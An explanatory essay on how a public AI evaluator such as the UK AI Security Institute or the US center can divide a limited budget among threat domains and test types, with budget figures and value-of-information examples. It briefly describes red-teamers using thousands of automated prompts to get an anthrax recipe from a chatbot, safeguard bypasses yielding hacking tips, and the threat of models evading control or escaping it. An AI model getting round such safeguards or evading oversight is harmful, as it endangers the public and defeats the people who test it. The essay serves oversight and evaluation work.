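# How a Government AI Evaluator Can Divide a Limited Budget Among Threats and Types of Test

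## What does a public AI evaluator do, and what can it spend?

A public AI evaluator is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks meant to stop people from misusing a model. The UK announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US founded an institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

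Neither the British nor the American body can order a company to change or withhold a model. Companies agree to give them access, often before a model's public release, and the testers report their findings to the developer and to other parts of government. They don't certify models as safe, because the science is too young, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote before it changed its name. Their findings are useful only if a developer or a minister acts on them.

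### What they look for

A threat domain is a class of serious harm that tests look for. Examples include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, where an AI system acts on its own in ways that people cannot easily oversee or stop. To assess loss of control, AISI studies whether models can do AI research unaided, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. AISI also studies manipulation, and last year it published evidence that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. The US center is also interested in foreign models, including whether they contain backdoors, hidden behaviors that a developer or an intruder could trigger later.

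A single test covers only a small part of a domain. AISI's staff found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area did not show that the model would be little help to an attacker in the others. They therefore try to start from a path to harm (who attacks, by what steps, and where a model would help) and build tests for each step. This requires experts, and often secret information about real attackers, before testing begins.

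### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of test is the screening suite, a set of questions or short tasks that a computer scores. Testers might ask a model why a laboratory procedure failed, then have a second AI model mark the answer against a rubric from domain experts. They can run hundreds of such questions on every new model. But the questions don't reflect how people actually use models, and the automatic marker makes mistakes. AISI's staff warned against drawing strong conclusions from these scores alone.

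In an agentic test, the model uses tools to work through a long task. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. A simpler format is "capture the flag", where testers hide a piece of text in a target computer and the model has to find it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the text or does not.

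In red-teaming, skilled people, often with automated help, try to make a model or its safeguards fail. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. Red-teamers can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. But they cover fewer cases, and AISI's teams usually tried each scenario only once.

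An uplift study is an experiment on people. Researchers might give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory planning task. One group can use internet search, and the other can use search and an AI model. The difference in how well the groups do is the uplift. Only these studies directly measure whether a model makes people more capable, but they are slow and hard to design, and no evaluator can run one for every danger. AISI uses them partly to interpret the results of cheaper tests. Once a study has shown how capable a model must be to provide uplift, AISI can use a screening suite to track which new models reach that level.

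### Ability and safeguards

Before running any of these tests, an evaluator must decide whether to measure ability or safeguards. A test of ability measures what a model can do when no safeguards restrict it. A test of safeguards measures how much effort someone needs to get forbidden help from the product the public will use. Confusing the two produces misleading results. For example, a model that refuses a question about nerve agents scores zero whether or not it knows the answer.

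To test ability, AISI therefore wants a "helpful only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. It also wants to be able to switch off other safeguards and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Testers then spend time on elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools and settings to get the model to show its full ability, because a dangerous model can look harmless if this is done poorly.

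To test safeguards, evaluators attack the version meant for release. AISI's red team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. Six hours of expert work would not stop a foreign intelligence service, but it may deter a casual attacker. Developers can often patch a weak filter once they learn about it, but a dangerous ability stays in the model behind the filter.

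### The British budget

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million. The £360 million sometimes reported in the press is the government's total backing, not a yearly budget. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so it does not have to pay for all the computing it uses. Not all of the £66 million goes on testing. The institute also does its own research on how to align and control AI systems, and it can mobilize more than £15 million in grants.

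Until the summer of 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. A new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then dissolved the department. According to the Institute for Government, responsibility for AI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet and to the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, complained in the House of Lords that such a reorganization takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models.

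HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an AI package in late October, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported AISI's share as an additional £120 million. The effect on AISI's annual budget depends on the period the money covers. If spent in one year, it would nearly triple the budget. Over four years, it would add £30 million a year, a little under half of the present figure.

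### The American budget

The US center began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and foreign AI. By early November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an order that President Trump signed on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) used the term "super intelligence" to announce the order.

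The center's budget is given as either $10 million or $15 million, and both figures are right. The first is the maximum Congress appropriated for the center for fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the law, which provides "up to $10,000,000" for the center, within at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. The second figure adds half of a $10 million loan that the center received across fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. The loan period ended with the fiscal year on September 30, so $10 million is now the better figure unless some of the loan remains unspent.

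The choice of US budget figure also explains why press comparisons with Britain disagree. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put the center's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that AISI had almost six times the US center's funding and more than three times its staff. Britain's $88 million is almost nine times $10 million and almost six times $15 million. If the staff ratio refers to technical staff, the US center has about 30.

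The administration's budget request for NIST would raise the center's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The extra money would go to testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyzing Chinese models, and tracking AI progress.

Congress has not settled the matter. The House's version of the spending bill would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, slightly less than even the administration wanted, so a bigger center would have to fit within a smaller laboratory budget. A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, went through the House Science Committee's drafting session in late June. It would write the center's job into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that the House's budget rules allowed. A more ambitious draft from Representatives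 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million, but they had not introduced it by July. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five fiscal 2027 funding bills on November 12. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The House and Senate still have to agree. Until they do, the government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies to the previous year's rate. The resolution expires on December 11, and funding levels have not been settled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. In early December 2026, the center probably still has about $10 million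 a year to spend.

### What a budget pays for

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to spend more on the center, has produced the most detailed public cost estimate for such a body. IFP describes two versions. A limited center, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. An equipped center, at $84 million a year, would do all the work to prepare the government for advanced AI that the Trump administration asked of it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan.

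The calculation starts from people. IFP takes a salary of $195,200, the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and the other costs of employing someone at NIST. That gives about $350,000 a year for each technical employee. It adds 10% for other overhead. On top of this staff-and-overhead base it puts another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. If the overhead is 10% of the full staff cost, the whole budget comes to

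number of staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18,

or about $454,000 per person. Running the formula backwards shows roughly what different budgets would pay for:

| Annual budget | Staff and overhead | Contracts and grants | Computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (current appropriation) | $8.5 million | $0.8 million | $0.7 million | 22 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | $12.7 million | $1.3 million | $1.0 million | 33 |
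| $26 million (IFP's limited center) | $22.0 million | $2.2 million | $1.8 million | 57 |
| $28 million (fiscal 2027 request) | $23.7 million | $2.4 million | $1.9 million | 62 |
| $84 million (IFP's equipped center) | $71.2 million | $7.1 million | $5.7 million | 185 |

By a rough calculation, at $350,000 per technical person, the current $10 million appropriation pays for at most 28 people and leaves almost nothing for computing, outside experts or volunteers for an uplift study. Some of those 28 would have to write standards, brief officials and deal with companies instead of running tests.

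These numbers are rough. IFP applies one salary to all staff, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. Its estimate for the equipped center is close to what Britain actually spends, but this is weak confirmation because IFP had already checked its estimates against AISI's staffing.

Two of IFP's assumptions look optimistic. The first is that a finished suite of evaluations will last for many years before it needs major updates. IFP sets aside $24.6 million of the $84 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. But models already complete AISI's 32-step network attack, and a test can't distinguish between leading models once they all pass it. The second is that the computing budget can be tied to payroll, when the cost of an agentic test depends on how long the testers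 let the model work.

### What else runs short

Besides money, evaluators run short of specialists' time, weeks to test a model before its release, and secure places to work.

Specialists are scarce because the companies under test want to hire the same people. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, about $195,000, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. The US center can offer about the same on the ordinary pay scale and needs special hiring authority to go higher. It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Experts on some subjects work elsewhere in government. IFP expects the center to build its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear threats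 with the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security, which saves money on salaries but makes the work depend on another agency's schedule.

Time with the model is even harder to get. AISI's early account describes three tiers of testing, where a worrying result at one tier leads to the next. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and report the results. The second tier, with hand-made elicitation and some red-teaming, takes another one to two weeks. Full red-teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, can take several more weeks. A model that raises concern at every tier could therefore need well over a month of testing, and the developer decides how long the testers get. The institute called these tiers an ideal it was still working toward. To save time, it writes its methods and a draft report before the model arrives,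 and it has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model. Neither step helps an evaluator if the company does not give it access. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the US to get access for safety testing.

Secure facilities matter because testers handle unreleased commercial models, working methods for breaking safeguards and, in some domains, details of how to build weapons. AISI divides its staff into groups that see only the information they need, gives each company and each test a code name, and regularly hires people to try to break into its own systems. An evaluator can pay an outside firm to write cyber puzzles, but work that draws on classified intelligence is harder to outsource because the contractor would need its own secure rooms and staff with security clearances.

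All this delays the effect of any new money. If Congress granted the full $28 million, the center could support about 40 more staff than it can under the current appropriation, by IFP's formula. It would have to recruit, vet and house them before it could run many more tests.

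## How much is an evaluation worth before it is run?

Before running a test, an evaluator can estimate how much the result is likely to improve somebody's decision, and compare that with the price of the test. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information.

The idea comes from business statistics. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reprinted 2000) applied probability and utility theory to sampling problems, such as how many items a buyer should inspect before accepting a batch. Ronald Howard developed the idea in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, using the example of a company that bids for a contract without knowing its rivals' bids. Howard asked how much the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest one.

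The calculation uses expected losses. To find the expected loss of a choice, multiply each loss it might lead to by the probability of that loss, and add up the results. Then

value of information = expected loss of the best choice made now − expected loss when the choice can follow the result.

Perfect information is a result that is always right. Real tests give imperfect information, because they miss some dangerous models and flag some harmless ones. Perfect information is always worth at least as much as imperfect information about the same question, so its value is the most a real test could be worth. If that value is less than the test's cost, the evaluator can drop the test without estimating its accuracy.

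This version of the formula treats a 1% chance of losing £100m as just as bad as a certain loss of £1m. A government may reasonably be more cautious. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two alternatives for people who care about risk. Raiffa and Schlaifer's measure is the gain in expected utility, and Howard's is the most that someone should be willing to pay for the information. The paper advises against using Raiffa and Schlaifer's measure to compare information across different decisions when attitudes to risk matter. The examples below use plain expected losses in money.

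### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody restrains it, it will cause £500m of harm. The government can require safeguards that cost £20m and remove 80% of the harm. All these figures are invented.

Without a test, the government can either do nothing or require safeguards. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10% of £500m, or £50m. Requiring safeguards costs £20m and leaves a 10% chance of £100m of harm, for an expected total of £30m. So the government should require safeguards.

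Now add a test with 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of dangerous models, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of harmless ones. The government requires safeguards only if the test flags the model. There are four possible outcomes:

| Model and result | Probability | Loss if this happens | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, flagged | 8% | £120m | £9.6m |
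| Dangerous, cleared | 2% | £500m | £10.0m |
| Harmless, flagged | 9% | £20m | £1.8m |
| Harmless, cleared | 81% | £0 | £0 |

The total is £21.4m. Without a test the government expects to lose £30m, so the test is worth £8.6m. With perfect information the government would pay for safeguards only on a dangerous model. Its expected loss would be 10% of £120m, or £12m, so perfect information is worth £18m.

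If the test's sensitivity falls to 50%, the test is worth nothing, because the government should require safeguards whatever the result. Safeguards cost £20m and prevent £400m of harm if the model is dangerous, so they are worth requiring whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. A model that passes this weaker test still has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous. The test has value only if its sensitivity is above about 57%.

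It may seem odd that a test that catches half of all dangerous models has no value. The reason is that the government was going to require safeguards anyway. The test can't catch anything that this policy would have let through. All it can do is save the £20m on models that turn out to be harmless, at the risk of also removing safeguards from a dangerous one. For this model, the whole calculation reduces to

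value of test = £18m × specificity − £38m × (1 − sensitivity),

or zero if that comes out negative. The £18m is the cost of safeguards multiplied by the 90% chance that the model is harmless. The £38m is the extra loss from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, £380m, multiplied by the 10% chance that the model is dangerous. One more percentage point of sensitivity is worth £380,000, about twice as much as one more point of specificity.

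### Why a more frightening model can be less worth testing

The same test, with its original 80% sensitivity, has a very different value on models that look more or less dangerous beforehand:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Expected loss without a test | Value of the test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No safeguards | £2.5m | £0 | £1.9m |
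| 2% | No safeguards | £10m | £4.1m | £7.6m |
| 5% | Either | £25m | £13.3m | £19m |
| 10% | Safeguards | £30m | £8.6m | £18m |
| 20% | Safeguards | £40m | £0 | £16m |

The test is worth most at 5%, where the government has no reason to prefer requiring safeguards over releasing the model without them. At 0.5%, even a flagged model is probably harmless, so the government would ignore the result. At 20%, even a cleared model is too risky to release without safeguards. An evaluator that always tests the most alarming model first may be spending its money where the result matters least, provided that the government would require safeguards even without a test.

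Greater harm can also make a test less valuable. If the harm in the original example were £1 billion, the value of the test would fall from £8.6m to £0.6m, because a missed danger would cost twice as much. Perfect information would still be worth £18m. So when the possible harm is extreme, a test has to be very sensitive to justify relaxing safeguards. The estimate of the worst losses is therefore important, but it is hard to make, as the next section explains.

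The evaluator also has to subtract the cost of the test, including any benefits the public loses while a release is delayed. A test worth £8.6m is worth running if it costs £1m. If it also delays a useful model by a month, and the delay costs the public £10m, it is not worth running before release. The evaluator could still run it afterwards, although the result could then prevent only some of the harm.

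### Who has to act on the result?

A result is valuable only if it can change a decision. A lecture in *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, gives the example of an investor who already plans to buy risky stock. If an expert correctly predicts that the market will rise, the investor buys the same stock as before, so only a different forecast could have been worth money.

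So far the example has assumed that the government always follows the test result. If officials instead follow it one time in ten, and otherwise require safeguards as they would have done without the test, the test's value falls from £8.6m to £860,000. Improving the test cannot make up for this loss, because even perfect information would be worth only £1.8m.

Legal power affects this calculation because it can make officials or companies more likely to act on a result and can change what happens when there is no result. If the government could not require safeguards and the developer would release the model without any, the expected loss without a test would be £50m instead of £30m. A test that the developer voluntarily followed every time would then be worth £28.6m, more than three times the £8.6m it is worth to a government that can require safeguards. If the developer followed it three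 times in ten, it would be worth the same £8.6m.

But the public is much worse off in the last case. Its expected loss with the test is about £41m, compared with £21m where the government can require safeguards and follows the result. So an evaluator shouldn't judge its government's powers by the value of its tests. A weak evaluator's tests can be worth a lot because little else would prevent the harm.

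The UK's AISI works mainly through persuasion of this kind. Transformer reported that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by the US center. AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Some of the difference between the two bodies must come from AISI's larger budget. Still, when a developer fixes a weakness that a test revealed, the test has changed a decision, even though no law required the fix.

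Agreeing on a response beforehand can make action more likely. In an early 2025 call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy described "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a specific step, such as pausing training or improving security, if a model reaches a given level of ability. Such commitments also make a test's value easier to estimate, because the evaluator knows what each result is supposed to lead to. But they need tests that can show real danger, and Open Philanthropy worried that existing tests were not good enough for this.

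### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

The best recent example of a disputed link between testing and decisions is a US case from June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the US. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

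The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A senior official gave another reason for the controls, saying that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the national security concerns (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*).

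An evaluation could have tested whether the bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't already get from other models. Anthropic later compared Fable with weaker models and said that many of them could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an interest in this result, so an independent check would have been valuable. If it had confirmed the result and officials had listened, the government might have avoided a shutdown of the models that lasted more than two weeks.

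According to Transformer, the US center seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its leader, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But the center's evaluations "seem to have had little influence" on what happened. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and nobody in the government or the companies had a legal duty to listen to the center.

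The evidence on whether testing helped end the shutdown is more mixed. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after this change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). This suggests the tests helped officials justify lifting the controls on June 30. But Transformer reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to restore access. And if the original safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, that finding was a reason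 not to impose the controls at all.

The center hasn't published its own account, so outsiders can't tell how much its results mattered. Most likely, they had little effect on the shutdown and perhaps some on the reopening. If so, an evaluator planning next year's tests could reasonably expect officials to follow few of its results, unless the rules change.

The government did have a procedure for testing models before release, but it was new and voluntary. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the shutdown. The order provides for classified tests of cyber abilities and asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized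 this arrangement because nobody outside can catch mistakes. The arrangement also means the center's result may be only one input to another agency's decision.

### What would a power to block models change?

Congress is considering three bills that would give the government more formal power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

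Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act ties tests to decisions most directly, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is looser, with no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organizations to do the testing. Under these bills, a public evaluator's own tests might be most valuable for checking the private testers' work, for example by repeating a few of their evaluations.

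The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. Until then, only a very alarming result would be likely to lead to action.

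Suppose that, in the worked example, the government could also block the model, which would prevent all the harm but cost the public £60m in lost benefits. Without a test, safeguards are still the best choice. After a positive test, blocking becomes slightly better than safeguards, which raises the test's value from £8.6m to £9.8m. The gain is small because more than half of the models this test flags are harmless. If the test's specificity were 99% instead of 90%, the power to block would add £4.4m to its value. So a government that gains the power to stop a release has more reason to pay for accurate tests, and an evaluator with only crude tests gains little from the new power.

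The evaluator also has to finish its tests in time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argued that a legal requirement to test before release would be only as effective as the center's capacity allowed, because the center would have to keep up with every frontier model. The institute suggested that, with about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry to do it. That is plausible for a handful of large releases a year, but the budget figures in section 1 show how few people the center can afford now.

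New laws could also make testing less valuable. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. If a law takes away an option, tests that might have led someone to choose that option lose value.

### Do most evaluations change nothing?

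A sceptic can use this formula to argue that governments should run far fewer tests. Many results can be predicted from the last model's scores. Others arrive after the developer has announced a release date, or come from tests too unlike real attacks to persuade anyone to delay a profitable product. If no plausible score would change what the developer or the government does, the test is worth nothing, however good the science. On this view, companies and governments use evaluations to look careful while they do what they had already planned.

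Some people who want more regulation share part of this view. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short unless Congress paired it with binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). They still wanted mandatory, independent evaluations, so their complaint was about what happens after the test.

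The sceptic is right about any test meant only to inform a release decision that nobody will change, but test results can affect other decisions too.

A result can warn of a danger that has not arrived yet. Suppose that next year's model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that preparing now would cost £5m and prevent £40m of harm if it is. Without more information, waiting has an expected loss of £4m, slightly less than the cost of preparing. A perfect forecast would let the government prepare only when necessary, which cuts the expected loss to £0.5m. The forecast is therefore worth £3.5m, even if it changes nothing about this year's model. The formula can account for this as long as the evaluator includes the later decision and doesn't assume that today's test predicts the future perfectly.

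Some evidence suggests that warnings change policy. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that Trump administration officials dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI for months, then shifted remarkably after Anthropic announced Mythos and its cyber abilities in April. That announcement came from the company, so the shift doesn't show that a public evaluator's report would have had the same effect. Some lawmakers want the center to provide such warnings itself. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, announced by Rep. Whitesides's office, would direct it to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors.

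Publishing a result can add value because people outside government can act on it too. A bank might delay using a model, or a hospital might patch its computers sooner. The evaluator adds up the expected savings for everyone who would act differently. If 1,000 organizations each saved £2,000, a published result would be worth £2m to them. In the basic formula, free information can't do harm, because a single decision-maker can always ignore it. But attackers can read a published report too, so the evaluator has to subtract any damage it helps them do.

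None of this value exists if the results stay secret. ABC News contrasted the US center, which has stopped publishing its research, with the federal highway safety agency, which publishes its crash test data. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that, as of September 10, the White House had not published the voluntary framework for testing models that it finalized in August. Under these conditions, an American evaluator should count little or no value from public knowledge, while AISI, which publishes, can count more.

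Evaluators also learn how to run better tests by running early ones. In the worked example, raising sensitivity from 80% to 85% adds £1.9m to the value of each later test. If the evaluator expects to test ten similar models, a pilot that achieves this improvement is worth £19m, even if nobody acts on the pilot's own result. Open Philanthropy wanted research on how cheap and expensive tests relate, partly so that evaluators could tell when an expensive one was necessary. Improving later tests is a good reason to run some early ones, but an evaluator could use it to justify almost any test. The evaluator should have to say which later test will improve, by roughly how much, and how many models it will use that test on before models become too capable for it.

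Deterrence is harder to include because the basic formula treats the chance of danger as fixed, while a developer that expects a serious test may be more careful before the test happens. The evaluator can account for this by comparing a world with a testing program to one without. If the prospect of testing lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 8%, the expected loss with the test falls from £21.4m to £17.5m. The program is then worth £12.5m compared with no testing, and £3.9m of that comes from deterrence. This £3.9m comes from the expectation of testing rather than from any single result, and it depends on developers believing that a bad result would lead to a blocked release, a lawsuit or bad publicity.

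Nobody can observe the careless releases that a testing program prevented, so any figure for deterrence is mostly a guess. One hint is that after the June shutdown, Anthropic promised the government expanded access before release, technical staff to work alongside the testers, and computing for government tests. Bove's report linked these promises to a wish to avoid more delays. But the threat to Anthropic was another sudden order from the Commerce Department, and the center's tests seem to have had little to do with the first one.

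## Which threat domains should be tested first?

The value-of-information formula compares tests that an evaluator could already run. But the evaluator has to choose which threat domains to build tests for long before those tests exist. It knows little about any of the domains at that point, so it needs some way to rank them.

One option is to rank by expected loss. Another is to rank by the worst plausible case, whatever its chance. An evaluator could also start where models are nearest to a dangerous threshold, a level of ability at which serious harm becomes much more likely, or where a test would reduce uncertainty most. These rules can give four different orders, as in this table of invented figures:

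| Scenario | Expected loss per year | Worst plausible loss | Time until models reach the threshold | Chance of misjudging a model, without a test and with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud | £2bn | £5bn | 12 months | 10%, 5% |
| Attack on the power grid | £1bn | £100bn | 1 month | 20%, 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | £0.5bn | £10,000bn | 4 months | 40%, 15% |
| AI system escaping control | £0.2bn | £50,000bn | 9 months | 30%, 28% |

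Ranking the threats by expected loss puts fraud first and an escaping AI system last. Ranking them by worst case exactly reverses that order. The power grid comes first when threats are ranked by nearness, and the pandemic comes first when they are ranked by uncertainty, because the pandemic test cuts the chance of a mistake by 25 percentage points.

Each rule has drawbacks. Expected loss depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Ranking by worst case favors the domain with the most extreme imagined scenario. Ranking by nearness ignores the size of the harm, and another test of ability adds little once models have passed a threshold. Ranking by uncertainty favors domains that are easy to test, and it counts a mistake about fraud as heavily as a mistake about a pandemic.

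### Why averages break down for rare disasters

Expected loss is an unreliable rule for rare disasters, even though it looks like the most sensible one. Suppose a disaster that costs £200bn strikes once every 200 years on average, so its expected cost is £1bn a year. Twenty years of records have a 90% chance of containing no such disaster, which would put the average loss at zero. If they contained one, the average would be £10bn a year.

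The problem is worse when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger losses become rarer only slowly. In a standard model, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss and α controls how quickly large losses become rare. The average loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. If the smallest loss is £1m, the average is £11m when α is 1.1 and £101m when α is 1.01. Even with 100 past incidents, an analyst's estimate of α would typically be off by about 0.1, so the analyst could not tell these two cases apart.

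The economist Martin Weitzman took this further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have to estimate the spread of possible climate outcomes from limited data, and Weitzman showed that allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate makes the predicted outcomes heavy-tailed. He also assumed that each further loss of consumption hurts people more the less they have left, and that this added harm grows without limit as consumption falls toward zero. The harm then grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

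He did not conclude that society should spend everything on preventing climate change. An analyst can get a finite answer by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, but the answer depends heavily on that limit. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about how likely extreme losses are and how averse people are to risk. His objection is a good reason not to treat the expected loss from AI as infinite. But an evaluator still has to choose a limit on the worst loss and estimate how likely extreme losses are, with far less data than climate scientists have.

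Governments also face several possible catastrophes at once, and Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) showed that they can't judge each one separately. Suppose people would permanently give up 20% of their consumption to remove a catastrophe, and removing it would cost 15%. That is a good deal. Now suppose there are three such catastrophes. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the government should choose the set of projects with the highest score:

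score = (1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ (1 + cost) for each project in turn.

With a typical level of risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), each benefit is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and each cost is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Doing nothing scores 1, removing one catastrophe scores 1.063, removing two scores 1.084, and removing all three scores 1.075. So the government should remove only two, even though each project looks worthwhile alone. The third isn't worth removing because the benefits add up while the costs multiply, since each project leaves people poorer and makes the next one more painful to pay for.

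A few million pounds of testing won't make a country noticeably poorer, so this result matters less for the evaluator's own budget than for how the government responds to a worrying test. Stockpiling vaccines, protecting power grids and slowing AI development could all be very expensive. If an evaluator reports on each domain separately, ministers may get a list of measures they can't afford together.

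### Can a tiny probability decide the budget?

A one-in-a-million chance of an imagined catastrophe that costs £1 quadrillion (a million billion) has an expected loss of £1bn, the same as the attack on the power grid in the table. Nobody could show that the chance is one in a million rather than one in a billion, so anyone who wants more money for a domain can raise its expected loss by imagining a worse outcome.

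The other common objection is that guesses start to look like data once they are in a spreadsheet. The figures in the table above are invented, but a reader who saw them in a government report might assume that somebody had measured them.

Evaluators can partly address this uncertainty by putting an upper bound on the loss, by excluding a scenario until someone has described a path to harm with some evidence for each step, and by using ranges. If the expected loss is between £1.5bn and £2.5bn from fraud and between £0.05bn and £50bn from a pandemic, either could be bigger, and comparing the midpoints would hide this.

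Evaluators can also ask experts for probabilities, with reasons, and check how well the same experts predict near-term events. This is of limited help because forecasters can still disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did not close the gap.

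All these estimates may be wrong, so an evaluator should also set a minimum budget for each domain with a credible path to extreme harm. The minimum pays for a few specialists and a working set of tests, which an evaluator can't assemble in the month after a danger appears. An evaluator can reasonably choose these domains by their worst plausible case. The rest of the money is better divided by how near each threat is and what effect a test is likely to have, because an evaluator can find some evidence about both.

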